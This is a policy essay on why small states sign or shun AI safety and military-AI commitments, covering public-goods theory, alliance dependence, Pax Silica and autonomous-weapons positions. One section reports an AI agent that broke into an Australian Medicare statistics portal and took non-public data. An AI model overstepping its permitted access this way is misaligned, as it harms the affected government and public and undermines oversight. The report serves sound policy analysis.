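The break-even example assumes that risk falls in proportion to the number of states that hold back. That is reasonable for some dangers, such as armed groups getting hold of autonomous weapons, where each national stockpile adds to the total risk. But Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the supply of many public goods isn't the sum of individual contributions. Everyone gets only as much of a weakest-link good as the lowest contributor provides, while the supply of a best-shot good depends only on the highest contribution.

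A reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is close to a best-shot good. Once one institute has published it, every government can use it, and a second-best test adds little. A small state should usually leave this work to others unless it has a real chance of being the best at some part of it.

Keeping a dangerous model from leaking is closer to a weakest-link good, because one careless host is enough to cause a leak. Suppose the figures are the same as before, except that a single unrestrained state would bring about the whole harm. This state's restraint is then worth the full 100 if all the others hold back, and nothing if any of them does not. The state should therefore restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that all the others will, and its size no longer affects the decision.

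The number of other states matters. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all do is just above 5% with 28 others and just below it with 29. In a weakest-link problem, each state therefore has a strong reason to behave well if there are only a handful of them, but reason to give up hope and do as it likes if there are 100.

Laboratory evidence supports the ranking of incentives. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran games in which players contributed in turn. They found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods. Governments have a harder task than these players because they often cannot see whether others have contributed.

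Few international problems fit either extreme exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, where the lowest or highest contribution, respectively, matters most but the others also matter. They consider both types common, and their examples include dike building and atmospheric monitoring. AI safety probably falls between the extremes too. A second good testing institute would catch some of the first one's mistakes, and a leak from a badly guarded data centre would do less damage if other countries had prepared for it.

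### When a small host becomes the weakest link

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study how devices built into AI chips could let countries verify one another's conduct. They expect most real policy goals to require some assurance that all relevant actors follow the rules. Whether a small state is a relevant actor depends on the rule.

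A cheat would need to tamper with many chips, or stockpile many that lack the device, to break a limit on training powerful models, so a country with one modest data centre could not do much harm. Deploying or modifying an existing model in a forbidden way might take only a few compromised chips, although large-scale violations would take more. One compromised device could be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. A state with very little compute could therefore be irrelevant to a training limit and still be the weak point in efforts to keep a model secure.

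The choice of threshold also determines which states a treaty would cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate models above a certain amount of training compute. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. At the low end, a treaty would have to cover many more data centres, and therefore more of the small states that host them.

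Lax rules can have the same effect as loose control of chips, but only if developers can move. A company might train a model in a permissive country and sell it everywhere else. But if the large markets require the same safety tests wherever a model was trained, the permissive country has much less to offer.

A host that does attract such business also has more to lose by tightening its rules. Suppose the business is worth 30 to it. In the weakest-link example, it should now restrain itself only if it sees more than a 30% chance that everyone else will. The others would each lose 100 if it refused, so they could jointly pay it 30 to comply and still come out ahead. A supplier can get the same result more cheaply by threatening to withhold chips, as the United States can with data centres in the Gulf.

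### The breach of an Australian government portal

The figure used so far for the benefit of restraint is invented, but an incident in 2026 gives some idea of what a country without a frontier developer has at stake. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

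OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then disclosed it at the UN General Assembly, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports.

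Australia could not have prevented this by restraining its own AI industry. The model was American, OpenAI was using it internally, and no Australian regulator had authority over it. A duty on developers to report such incidents promptly would have helped, but Australia would need influence over other countries or their companies to secure one.

Australia did gain some influence afterwards. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to work with the country on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October and described new safeguards. It took an embarrassing incident to produce those promises, and they came from one company.

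The case also shows that some safety work is worth doing even if other countries do nothing. Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay, and it would benefit from a faster way of passing on warnings whatever anyone else did. A government has no reason to free-ride on that kind of work. The breach is also evidence that foreign models can harm a country that doesn't host them, but because the known damage was minor, it is only weak evidence about how large the harm could become.

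### Two blocs and a small state

Great powers face a different calculation. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have already agreed to limit AI and must each decide whether to cheat. If one cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses and they race.

The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and P(W|D) is the chance that the bloc that cheats first goes on to win. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

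U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. The 10% figure draws partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, a bloc gains by cheating only if its chance of winning afterward is at least 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep the chance below that. The threshold depends heavily on how much a bloc values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to about 56%.

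In this model, a bloc has a great deal to lose by cheating because it knows that doing so will end the agreement. A small state could neither start a race by cheating nor win one. The modest savings from not complying tempt it, and the threat of collapse does not deter it. An agreement that is stable between the two blocs could therefore still have many small states cheating.

A small state can matter to the blocs in one way, by changing how soon they would catch each other cheating. Suppose a bloc could hide a data centre in a third country, and that this would give it an 80% chance of winning (an invented figure), enough to make cheating worthwhile. If the third country let inspectors in and that cut the chance to 70%, cheating would no longer be worthwhile, so one small state's decision would determine whether the bloc cheated. That is much more influence than the four points in the break-even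 example, but a small state has it only when the blocs are already close to the threshold at which cheating becomes worthwhile.

In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. This assumption is especially doubtful for a small ally, which might do quite well if its protector won the race and could prefer that outcome to an agreement between the blocs.

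### Identity, law and domestic politics

Governments also make commitments for reasons outside these calculations. A country that sees itself as a defender of international law may sign because it thinks such a country should. Its courts or existing treaties may already require what the new agreement would. Voters can matter too. The Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law, which is planned for 2027 but will not bring most frontier developers under Australian control.

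The calculation can include all this. Pedersen and colleagues discuss prestige and status as rewards that give small NATO allies a reason to contribute, and a state that already meets a legal duty gives up less by making a new promise. But if every signature counts as proof of some hidden reward, nothing could disprove the theory. A more useful test is whether a state's conduct changes when the disadvantages of restraint change but its laws and self-image stay much the same. Finland's did when it left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

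Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that a country's identity may partly result from its size. People in small countries learn that even their large sacrifices barely affect the global balance, which may draw them towards neutralist or pacifist ideas. The Baltic states fit this argument poorly because they are small but among the least pacifist countries in Europe. A dangerous neighbour seems to shape a country's outlook at least as much as its size does.

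Identity and law probably have the most influence when a government would lose little by signing a commitment. It can then act on its self-image, as with the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, which have required very little. When restraint would leave a country open to attack, officials have to defend the decision to their armed forces and voters, and a reputation for good citizenship is a much weaker argument.

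## How much does dependence on an ally decide what a small state will sign?

Besides their own soldiers and voters, officials in most of the seven states have to consider how a signature will look in Washington.

### Abandonment and entrapment

A state that relies on an ally for protection fears both abandonment, where the ally leaves it undefended, and entrapment, where the ally draws it into policies or wars it would rather avoid. Snyder (1984) argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that what a government does to reduce one fear tends to increase the other.

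A small state that doubts its protector will defend it can make itself a more valued partner by supporting the protector's positions, buying its weapons and avoiding agreements it dislikes. Each step makes abandonment less likely, but it also gives the protector less reason to consult the state and the protector's enemies more reason to target it. If the state then distances itself, for instance by backing a treaty that would restrict the protector's weapons, it again has reason to doubt that the protector will defend it.

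How far a small state will go to please its protector depends mainly on how much each needs the other. A state with no other source of help will go further than one that has a large army or hosts a base the protector could not replace. If the alliance clearly obliges the protector to defend the small state, abandonment is less likely, so the state can disagree more. A shared enemy has a similar effect, because the protector would probably fight that enemy anyway.

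Snyder thought the dilemma was more severe with several great powers than with the Cold War's two. The United States had its own reasons to defend Western Europe, so European governments could quarrel with it at little risk. Snyder considered this a major reason why NATO's disputes dragged on. If American protection is now less certain, his theory predicts more deference from Estonia in 2026 than from West Germany in 1984.

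Weak allies can also influence strong ones. Robert Keohane argued in *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) that minor partners of the United States often got their way. They bargained openly, for example over military bases, worked with whichever part of the American government shared their aims, and cultivated support among the American public. Snyder, in *Alliance politics*, later used the alliance dilemma to study influence between allies in 22 episodes of bargaining from the years before the First World War. So when a small ally and the United States take the same position on AI, the ally did not necessarily copy it.

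### Washington changes its position

Until 2025 it was hard to tell whether US allies supported rules for military AI out of loyalty or conviction, because the United States was itself promoting such rules. It endorsed the first two REAIM texts and launched its own Political Declaration at the 2023 summit. The non-binding declaration asks governments to review military AI for legality, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch it off.

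Klare reports that the American delegation turned against the General Assembly's military AI resolution in November 2025, saying the text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution mainly arranged talks, so the delegation was objecting to what those talks might lead to. Klare links the vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI, and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls would threaten their work.

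American officials have since made the same case to their partners. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a gathering in Washington that governments should see AI mainly through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The A Coruña declaration recommends testing systems and training operators, both of which were also in the American text of 2023. The quarrel therefore seems to be at least as much about who writes the rules as about their content.

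If dependence decided allies' positions, allies should have changed them when Washington reversed its own. On the military AI resolution, Israel followed Washington, but no NATO ally did.

The terms of the alliances might explain the difference. NATO's promise of mutual defence does not depend on how members vote at the UN. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, so it has more reason to keep American goodwill. But Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have no such treaty either, and neither voted against the resolution or abstained.

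Voting no is a conspicuous way to follow an ally. A nervous government can also just leave its name off a list.

### The missing Baltic and Polish signatures

Several people at the A Coruña summit told Reuters that some countries were reluctant to sign because of tension between the United States and its European allies and uncertainty about the future of transatlantic ties, according to Dawn. They did not publicly name the countries. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are obvious candidates, since all four are missing from the list of signatories and have strong reasons to fear abandonment. The Baltic Assembly (2024), which brings together members of the three Baltic parliaments, has stressed the "need for a permanent US presence" in the region.

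Geography makes pure coincidence unlikely. These four and Finland are the only EU members that border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave. The EU's fifth absentee was Slovakia. If five absentees were drawn at random from the 27 members, the chance that at least four would be border states is about 1 in 700. But the Baltic states coordinate closely on foreign policy, and if they made a single joint decision, the chance rises to about 1 in 34. Something about the region probably mattered, but it could be the Russian threat, reliance on American troops, or the habit of acting together.

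The case that the four followed the United States would be strongest if they had endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts and dropped out only when it did. If they had stayed out from the start, the American reversal would not explain their absence. The totals are consistent with both possibilities, because a fall from more than 60 supporters in 2024 to 45 endorsers does not show which governments left.

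Other decisions by the same governments suggest that they do not simply follow Washington. Two months before the summit, Estonia very probably voted for the military AI resolution that Washington opposed. In June 2025 the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, issued a statement on AI and human rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Freedom Online Coalition adopted joint statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) lists Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Slovakia among the supporters, but not the United States or Lithuania.

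Estonia has even helped run the kind of global process that American officials distrust. Its UN ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). This is only modest evidence of Estonian policy, because a co-chair's job is to manage a discussion, but a government determined to avoid offending Washington would probably have left the role to another country.

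These examples do not rule out the alliance explanation. In the UN vote, nearly every EU member voted the same way as Estonia, and the statement on human rights did not concern Estonia's army. At A Coruña, by contrast, each government had to decide whether to add its own name to a list of military practices that its main ally had declined to endorse.

Finland and Romania are harder to explain by dependence, because both rely on NATO and both signed. Finland stayed outside the alliance until 2023 and built a large reserve army in case it had to fight alone, so it may be less dependent on American troops than the Baltic states. Romania has no such tradition to explain why it signed.

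The Russian threat has the same weakness as an explanation. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, less than six weeks before the summit, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Poland was due to leave on 20 February, about two weeks after it. Governments that were abandoning one set of limits on their armies might well hesitate to accept another, even a voluntary one. But Finland, which was due to leave the same treaty on 10 January, endorsed the declaration.

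The most likely explanation is a combination of motives. Governments on Russia's border were already wary of detailed rules for their armed forces, and by 2026 signing would no longer have pleased their main ally, as it would have in 2023. In the break-even calculation, this removes the 3 points of goodwill that helped offset the disadvantages of restraint. US officials would not have needed to ask them to stay away. A clear account from one of the four foreign ministries would be better evidence than any of these inferences.

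### Chips, models and Pax Silica

Dependence on American technology gives the US government a second source of influence. American companies design the most advanced AI chips and train many of the frontier models, and the government can restrict who gets either.

Allies cannot count on equal treatment. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an AI export rule that gave 18 favoured partners easy access to advanced chips and limited sales to most other countries. Finland was among the 18, but the Baltic states and Poland were not. In the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the three ministers objected that the rule could divide the EU's single market and hold back their national AI industries. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May as part of a wider change of policy, so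 the episode is weak evidence for Keohane's argument. It does show that even very dependent allies will complain publicly when they think they are losing access to technology.

A government can lose access to models even faster. The National reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. Anthropic said the department was concerned that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands.

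Pax Silica is the main group through which Washington now organises technology partnerships. Washington launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. The group grew from seven signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington. Five of the seven states in this comparison are members, and four of those have also signed a declaration on protecting technology that ten governments agreed in San Francisco in November 2026.

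| State | Position in Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Joined April 2026 | Not signed |
| Estonia | Observer since June 2026 | Not signed |
| Israel | Founding signatory | Signed |
| Singapore | Founding signatory | Signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Joined January 2026 | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a member | Not signed |
| Qatar | Joined January 2026 | Signed |

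Members of the US-led Pax Silica alliance take on little that anyone could enforce. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the founding declaration as non-binding in its *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Participants pledged to strengthen supply chains, pursue joint investments and protect sensitive technology from hostile actors, according to JNS's *Israel joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to shape global AI economy*.

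Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement in June 2026 that comes closer to the subject of AI rules. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the governments "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", plan joint research and expect to explore exporting AI technology together. The statement mentions "secure and trusted" AI but does not commit its signatories to test models, report incidents or limit any use. Estonia, Qatar and the Emirates all signed it.

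The San Francisco Declaration has more demanding terms. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection. They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules that keep these from hostile actors, and proposed five working groups, including one on policies that favour innovation and another on security. Much of this aims to keep technology from rivals. It could make theft of a powerful model less likely, but it would not stop a member from building or using a dangerous one.

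On paper, a state can join Pax Silica and still support limits on military AI. At least ten governments that endorsed the A Coruña declaration, including Finland, joined the group after the summit. Estonia did not endorse the declaration and became only an observer. These admissions give no evidence that Washington used membership to punish governments that endorsed the declaration and reward those that did not. Nor can we tell from them whether signing would affect decisions on troops or arms sales.

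Members of Pax Silica hope for influence as well as goods. In *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026), from Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Margus Tsahkna presented observer status as a chance to deepen cooperation on hardware and energy, and as a sign that Estonia was helping to shape decisions about AI. The practical benefits may come more slowly. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* supports the project but notes that clear partnerships between governments and companies had yet to appear.

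Membership can also bring the risk of entrapment. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. A country that trades heavily with China may therefore suffer for moving closer to the United States, even if it never has to fight in an American war.

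### The Vassal's Wager

Some researchers who want to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, worry about a more extreme form of dependence that they call the "Vassal's Wager". A state too weak to win or stop an AI race allies itself with a superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty if that superpower wins. By then, the superpower might be so far ahead that nobody could make it keep its promises.

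Suppose, with invented figures, that the protector has a 60% chance of winning the race. Whoever wins, there is a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe that destroys everyone's independence. If the protector wins, there is a 70% chance that it respects its ally's sovereignty, while a victorious rival would not. The ally's chance of keeping its independence is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%.

A neutral state would do better only if there were more than a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) that the winner, whichever side it was, would leave it alone. The chance of catastrophe does not affect this comparison because it is the same for allies and neutrals. It still matters a great deal to both, and the researchers' main objection to the wager is that it leaves the superpowers in control of this danger. They would rather middle powers act together to stop the race.

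For some countries, neutrality is not a promising alternative to relying on an ally. Estonia was neutral when the Second World War began, and the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. If an Estonian government thinks a neutral state next to Russia has only a 10% chance of being left alone, relying on an ally looks much better, even though it might still fail.

Aligning with a superpower also has benefits that do not depend on anyone winning a race. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that an aligned state can get advanced technology sooner and avoid much of the cost of developing it. It says alignment may be the most rational choice for countries with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to a superpower.

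One example is the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project. The Emirates stopped aiming for full technological independence but used their money, energy and location to bargain for access to advanced models. Almheiri (2026), writing as the country's commercial attaché in Washington, said in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the country was "all in on the United States" in AI. The bargain gives the weaker side some protection because both sides have something to lose.

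That protection lasts only while the stronger partner still needs what the weaker one offers. Chatham House warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. It may have to accept standards it does not want, and it may lose access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. The order against Anthropic showed this on a small scale in June 2026, the same month that 35 countries signed the statement on AI opportunity. The National reported that a State Department representative, asked about the restrictions, said American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible. That may well be true, but an ally's hospital or bank could still lose a model it relied on.

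Chatham House advises aligned countries to get the terms in writing, including when a supplier may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to evaluate foreign systems and switch if necessary. These steps would help in an ordinary commercial or diplomatic dispute. They would help much less against a superpower that had already won the race in the wager, because it would have little to fear from breaking a contract.

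The usual alternative is to hedge by buying from several suppliers and keeping ties with rival powers. Chatham House thinks this suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the necessary expertise and face no immediate threat to their existence, although it can make every supplier suspicious. Singapore belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

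An aligned state can hedge on a smaller scale by signing safety declarations that its protector ignores. Finland has done this, and gains some goodwill from other European governments in case American support weakens. It has had to give up little so far, because the A Coruña declaration places no limit on American forces or companies. A treaty that restricted American weapons on Finnish soil, or the use of American models in Finnish data centres, would force Finland to make a much harder choice between its protector and the treaty.

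## Why do Finland and Estonia back rules on autonomous weapons that Israel opposes?

Finland, Estonia and Israel differ less in their views on autonomous weapons than in their UN votes. Finland wants new international rules, and Israel does not. Estonia has not joined Israel in voting against the UN resolutions, but it objects to a treaty, according to Creutz (2026) in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs. Creutz adds that Finland has never said clearly whether it wants a treaty.

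Finland and Estonia each have a small population and a much larger enemy, and expect technology to make up part of the difference. Finland (2025) told the UN Secretary-General that a technological edge can "compensate for numerical inferiority" and that autonomous systems are becoming more important in war. In *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the former Estonian diplomat Idarand drew the same lesson from Ukraine, where new technology had helped a smaller army against a larger one.

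### What Finland and Estonia mean by human control

In August 2018 Estonia and Finland submitted a joint paper on categorising autonomous weapons to the CCW's expert group. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will keeps it in its archive, *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Idarand cites the paper for Estonia's view that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life, from design and production to use, upgrades and disposal. On this view, every weapon involves some human decision, so Estonia saw little point in debating "fully autonomous" ones.

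Estonia (2019) argued in a statement to the same group that humans must keep ultimate control over the use of force, but that no separate rule of international law requires it. It described control as a practical way to ensure that an attack is lawful, so the amount needed depends on the weapon and the setting. By this reasoning, a state must establish before deployment that an operator can use the weapon lawfully. A commander may then rely on it only if confident that, given its fixed features and the situation at the time, its use will be lawful.

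Some critics argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Estonia replied that the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. For example, a commander with a munition that attacks any large vehicle it detects might lawfully use it on a forest road where only enemy tanks are moving, but not in a town full of buses.

While the two governments were working on definitions, Estonia was also developing an unmanned ground vehicle with Finland and Latvia, and hoped it would become a "European standard", according to Defense One's *Who's Leading the Western Response to Russia's Warbots?* (2018). Their interest in human control therefore did not come from a wish to stay out of military robotics.

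By December 2021, Finland and Estonia had taken different positions. Finland joined 15 other states in a statement at the CCW's review conference that accused some members of abusing the consensus rule. Idarand reports that the statement singled out the United States, Britain, India and Russia. Estonia did not join. It thought existing law could cover autonomous weapons, just as that law already covered cyber operations, which did not exist when states wrote most of the rules.

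### What Finland would ban, and what it would keep

Finland (2024) proposed two tiers of rules in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. The first would ban weapons that operate with no human involvement and outside a responsible human chain of command, meaning systems that can set their own objectives, or change or carry out their mission without human approval. The second would let states develop and use all other weapons with autonomous functions, subject to rules on human involvement, accountability, testing, legal review and foreseeable behaviour.

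In a key footnote, Finland wrote that meaningful human involvement "does not always require constant human-machine connection", provided the weapon's use is otherwise lawful. Such involvement does require a mission limited to set targets, a set area and a set time, with human approval for any substantial change.

Suppose a Finnish unit sends a drone against tanks 20 kilometres away and enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Under Finland's text, the drone could still choose a tank and attack if officers had limited it to tanks, one stretch of road and the next half hour. The text would probably ban a drone that could decide by itself to search the next village or attack lorries instead.

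Finland would accept either a binding agreement or a political one, and it wants the widest possible membership, including states that make and use these weapons. Creutz reports that Finland and the other Nordic countries were nonetheless among 42 states that called in September 2025 for negotiations based on two tiers.

Finland insisted in both of its submissions on keeping the freedom to develop lawful defence capabilities. Its planners seem to regard autonomous warfare as close or already here. The Finnish peace organisation Sadankomitea (2025) says the government's 2024 defence report gives the impression that armies have carried out operations in Ukraine with no human role. Sadankomitea objects that nobody has shown this, though it accepts that the human role has shrunk. Creutz also considers it unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone yet.

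### Estonia's robots

Estonia has a more visible industry to protect. Idarand describes many companies working on military robots, drones, swarms and loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target, then dive into it). The Estonian Defence Forces already used unmanned ground and aerial vehicles in support units, and the makers hoped to export them. As of early 2023, none of these companies was developing a lethal autonomous weapon, but Idarand worried that regulation or public hostility could discourage investment in the whole field.

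The best-known company, Milrem Robotics, has gone further than its government. Its ethics policy forbids developing any system that can fire a weapon without meaningful human control, and the company requires the same commitment from clients. Idarand notes that this earned Milrem a "highly responsible" rating from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, in a survey of 50 arms producers. A company can profit from a reputation for restraint, but it can also change its own policy.

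Both countries also buy weapons from Israel despite disagreeing with it over the rules. In 2023 Estonia ordered long-range loitering munitions from Israel Aerospace Industries, and Finland ordered the David's Sling air-defence system. Neither purchase commits the buyer to letting a machine choose its targets.

Estonian public opinion leaves the government room for almost any policy between a ban and no rules. In an Estonian Military Academy survey reported by Idarand, 89% thought it unacceptable to let autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions. But 60% accepted armed ground robots under strict rules, only 20% wanted to ban them, and 77% did not expect governments to agree on the matter. Israelis may be more comfortable with the weapons. In a 2018 Ipsos poll for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, 41% supported them, among the highest figures in any country. Idarand points out that such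 answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions "killer robots" or the protection of friendly troops.

### Israel's case against new rules

Israel argued to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and is sufficient for any future use of them in armed conflict. It also said, without explaining how, that these weapons can serve humanitarian as well as military ends and help armies comply with the law. According to Creutz, states that develop such weapons usually argue that the systems analyse data faster than people do, keep working when jamming cuts communications, and may hit targets more accurately.

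Israel's main legal objection is to treating human control over weapons as a rule in itself. It wrote that no rule of international law refers to such control, and that control is "not an end in and of itself". It made the same objection to treating responsibility, foreseeability, predictability or reliability as rules of the law of war. An army might need all of them to obey the law in a particular case. But if a treaty made them separate obligations, an army could break the law by failing to meet one of them in an otherwise lawful attack.

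Estonia's 2019 statement made nearly the same argument about human control as Israel's, but went on to describe the checks that a state and its commanders must carry out, and insisted that humans keep ultimate control. Israel set no minimum requirement, and said only that control "may be a relevant concept" in some circumstances.

Israel also insists that states discuss only *lethal* autonomous weapons, and only in the CCW, where it can block a decision. It warned that separate initiatives would undermine what the CCW had achieved. Israel was already reluctant in 2017. According to Reaching Critical Will, it told the expert group that year that autonomous weapons were still too difficult to define, while Finland urged states to agree on the weapons' critical functions.

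Neither of Israel's submissions to the Secretary-General argues, as opponents of a treaty often do, that it would bind only the states that comply. Idarand, on the Estonian side, comes closer to that argument, warning that regulation and public pressure could let less democratic and less responsible adversaries gain a military advantage. Idarand also doubts that anyone could verify a treaty, because the same drone may attack under remote control one day and choose its own target the next, and the wreckage may look identical. This is a serious objection to a ban on certain modes of use, but a weaker one to rules on testing and legal review, which a state can follow for its own benefit whether or not its enemies do.

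### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The argument about accuracy concerns both weapons and the choice of targets. A bomb that lands where its operator aims it can still kill the wrong person if the intelligence is wrong. In Gaza, the main dispute is about software that helps choose targets.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* cites a December 2023 Guardian report that Israel was using a system called the Gospel to select bombing targets. The Gospel mainly recommends buildings. In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described another system, Lavender, which identifies people as suspected members of armed groups. Six anonymous intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target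 before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

The army rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

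In both accounts, a person approves the strike. The accounts differ on how much that person checks, and an outsider would need the army's records to settle it. The officers' testimony is detailed and consistent enough to take seriously, but it does not show how often 20-second approvals happened, and a directive requiring careful review is not evidence that officers carried it out under pressure.

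On either account, Lavender is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, because it does not launch the attack. Creutz says it helps to "identify, track and attack" suspected Hamas members, and notes that states and manufacturers avoid saying whether such cases count as fully autonomous. A treaty with the narrow scope Israel prefers would probably not cover it. According to Idarand, Estonia proposed a wider scope in 2021 that would have included AI that supplies information about targets to human decision-makers. Estonia was thus willing to discuss the kind of software at the centre of the Gaza dispute, even though it rejects a new treaty.

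Israel's conduct has become a subject in the CCW. State of Palestine (2024), a paper submitted to the convention's annual meeting, accused Israel of using surveillance systems called Red Wolf and Blue Wolf to persecute Palestinians in Hebron and East Jerusalem. Palestine is a party to the conflict, so its account is not neutral. The paper also presents remote-controlled quadcopters as autonomous weapons, although a person flies them. But it gives some idea of the accusations Israeli diplomats can expect if the talks widen from future weapons to current operations.

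### The AI commitments Israel has accepted

Israel accepts some rules on AI. In its 2025 submission on military AI, Israel noted that it had endorsed the voluntary, American-led Political Declaration, and listed measures that states should take, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, and a responsible human chain of command. Much of this resembles what Finland wants from its second tier.

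On civilian AI, Israel adheres to the OECD's principles, which call for AI to be safe, transparent and accountable. It also joined the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Neither is binding. In September 2024 Israel signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which will bind the states that ratify it but does not cover national defence.

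Israel has therefore accepted voluntary principles for its army, and the binding text it has signed does not apply to the army. Finland and Estonia are in a similar position. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on both, with fines for companies, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. None of the three countries has yet accepted a binding international rule written specifically for military AI.

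### Testing four explanations

Four differences might explain why Israel votes against texts that Finland and Estonia accept or tolerate. Unlike Israel, Finland and Estonia belong to the European Union and have a formal defence guarantee from NATO. Israel also has a larger military AI industry and is using these systems in a war. Ukraine and Poland have different combinations of these conditions, so they are useful for testing the explanations.

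| State | Formal defence guarantee | EU member | Military AI industry | Using military AI in current combat | Autonomous weapons vote, 2024 | Autonomous weapons vote, 2025 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Yes, since 2023 | Yes | Some | No | For | For or absent | Endorsed |
| Estonia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Abstained | For or absent | Not endorsed |
| Poland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Abstained | Abstained | Not endorsed |
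| Ukraine | No | No | Yes | Yes | Abstained | For or absent | Endorsed |
| Israel | No | No | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Against | Not endorsed |

Israel and Ukraine match on all four conditions, but in 2025 Israel voted against the resolution and Ukraine did not, and only Ukraine endorsed the A Coruña declaration. Estonia and Poland also match each other on all four, but only Poland was still abstaining in 2025. The four explanations therefore cannot account for the record, even in combination, if each condition is treated as either met or unmet. The degree to which a country meets each condition may still matter.

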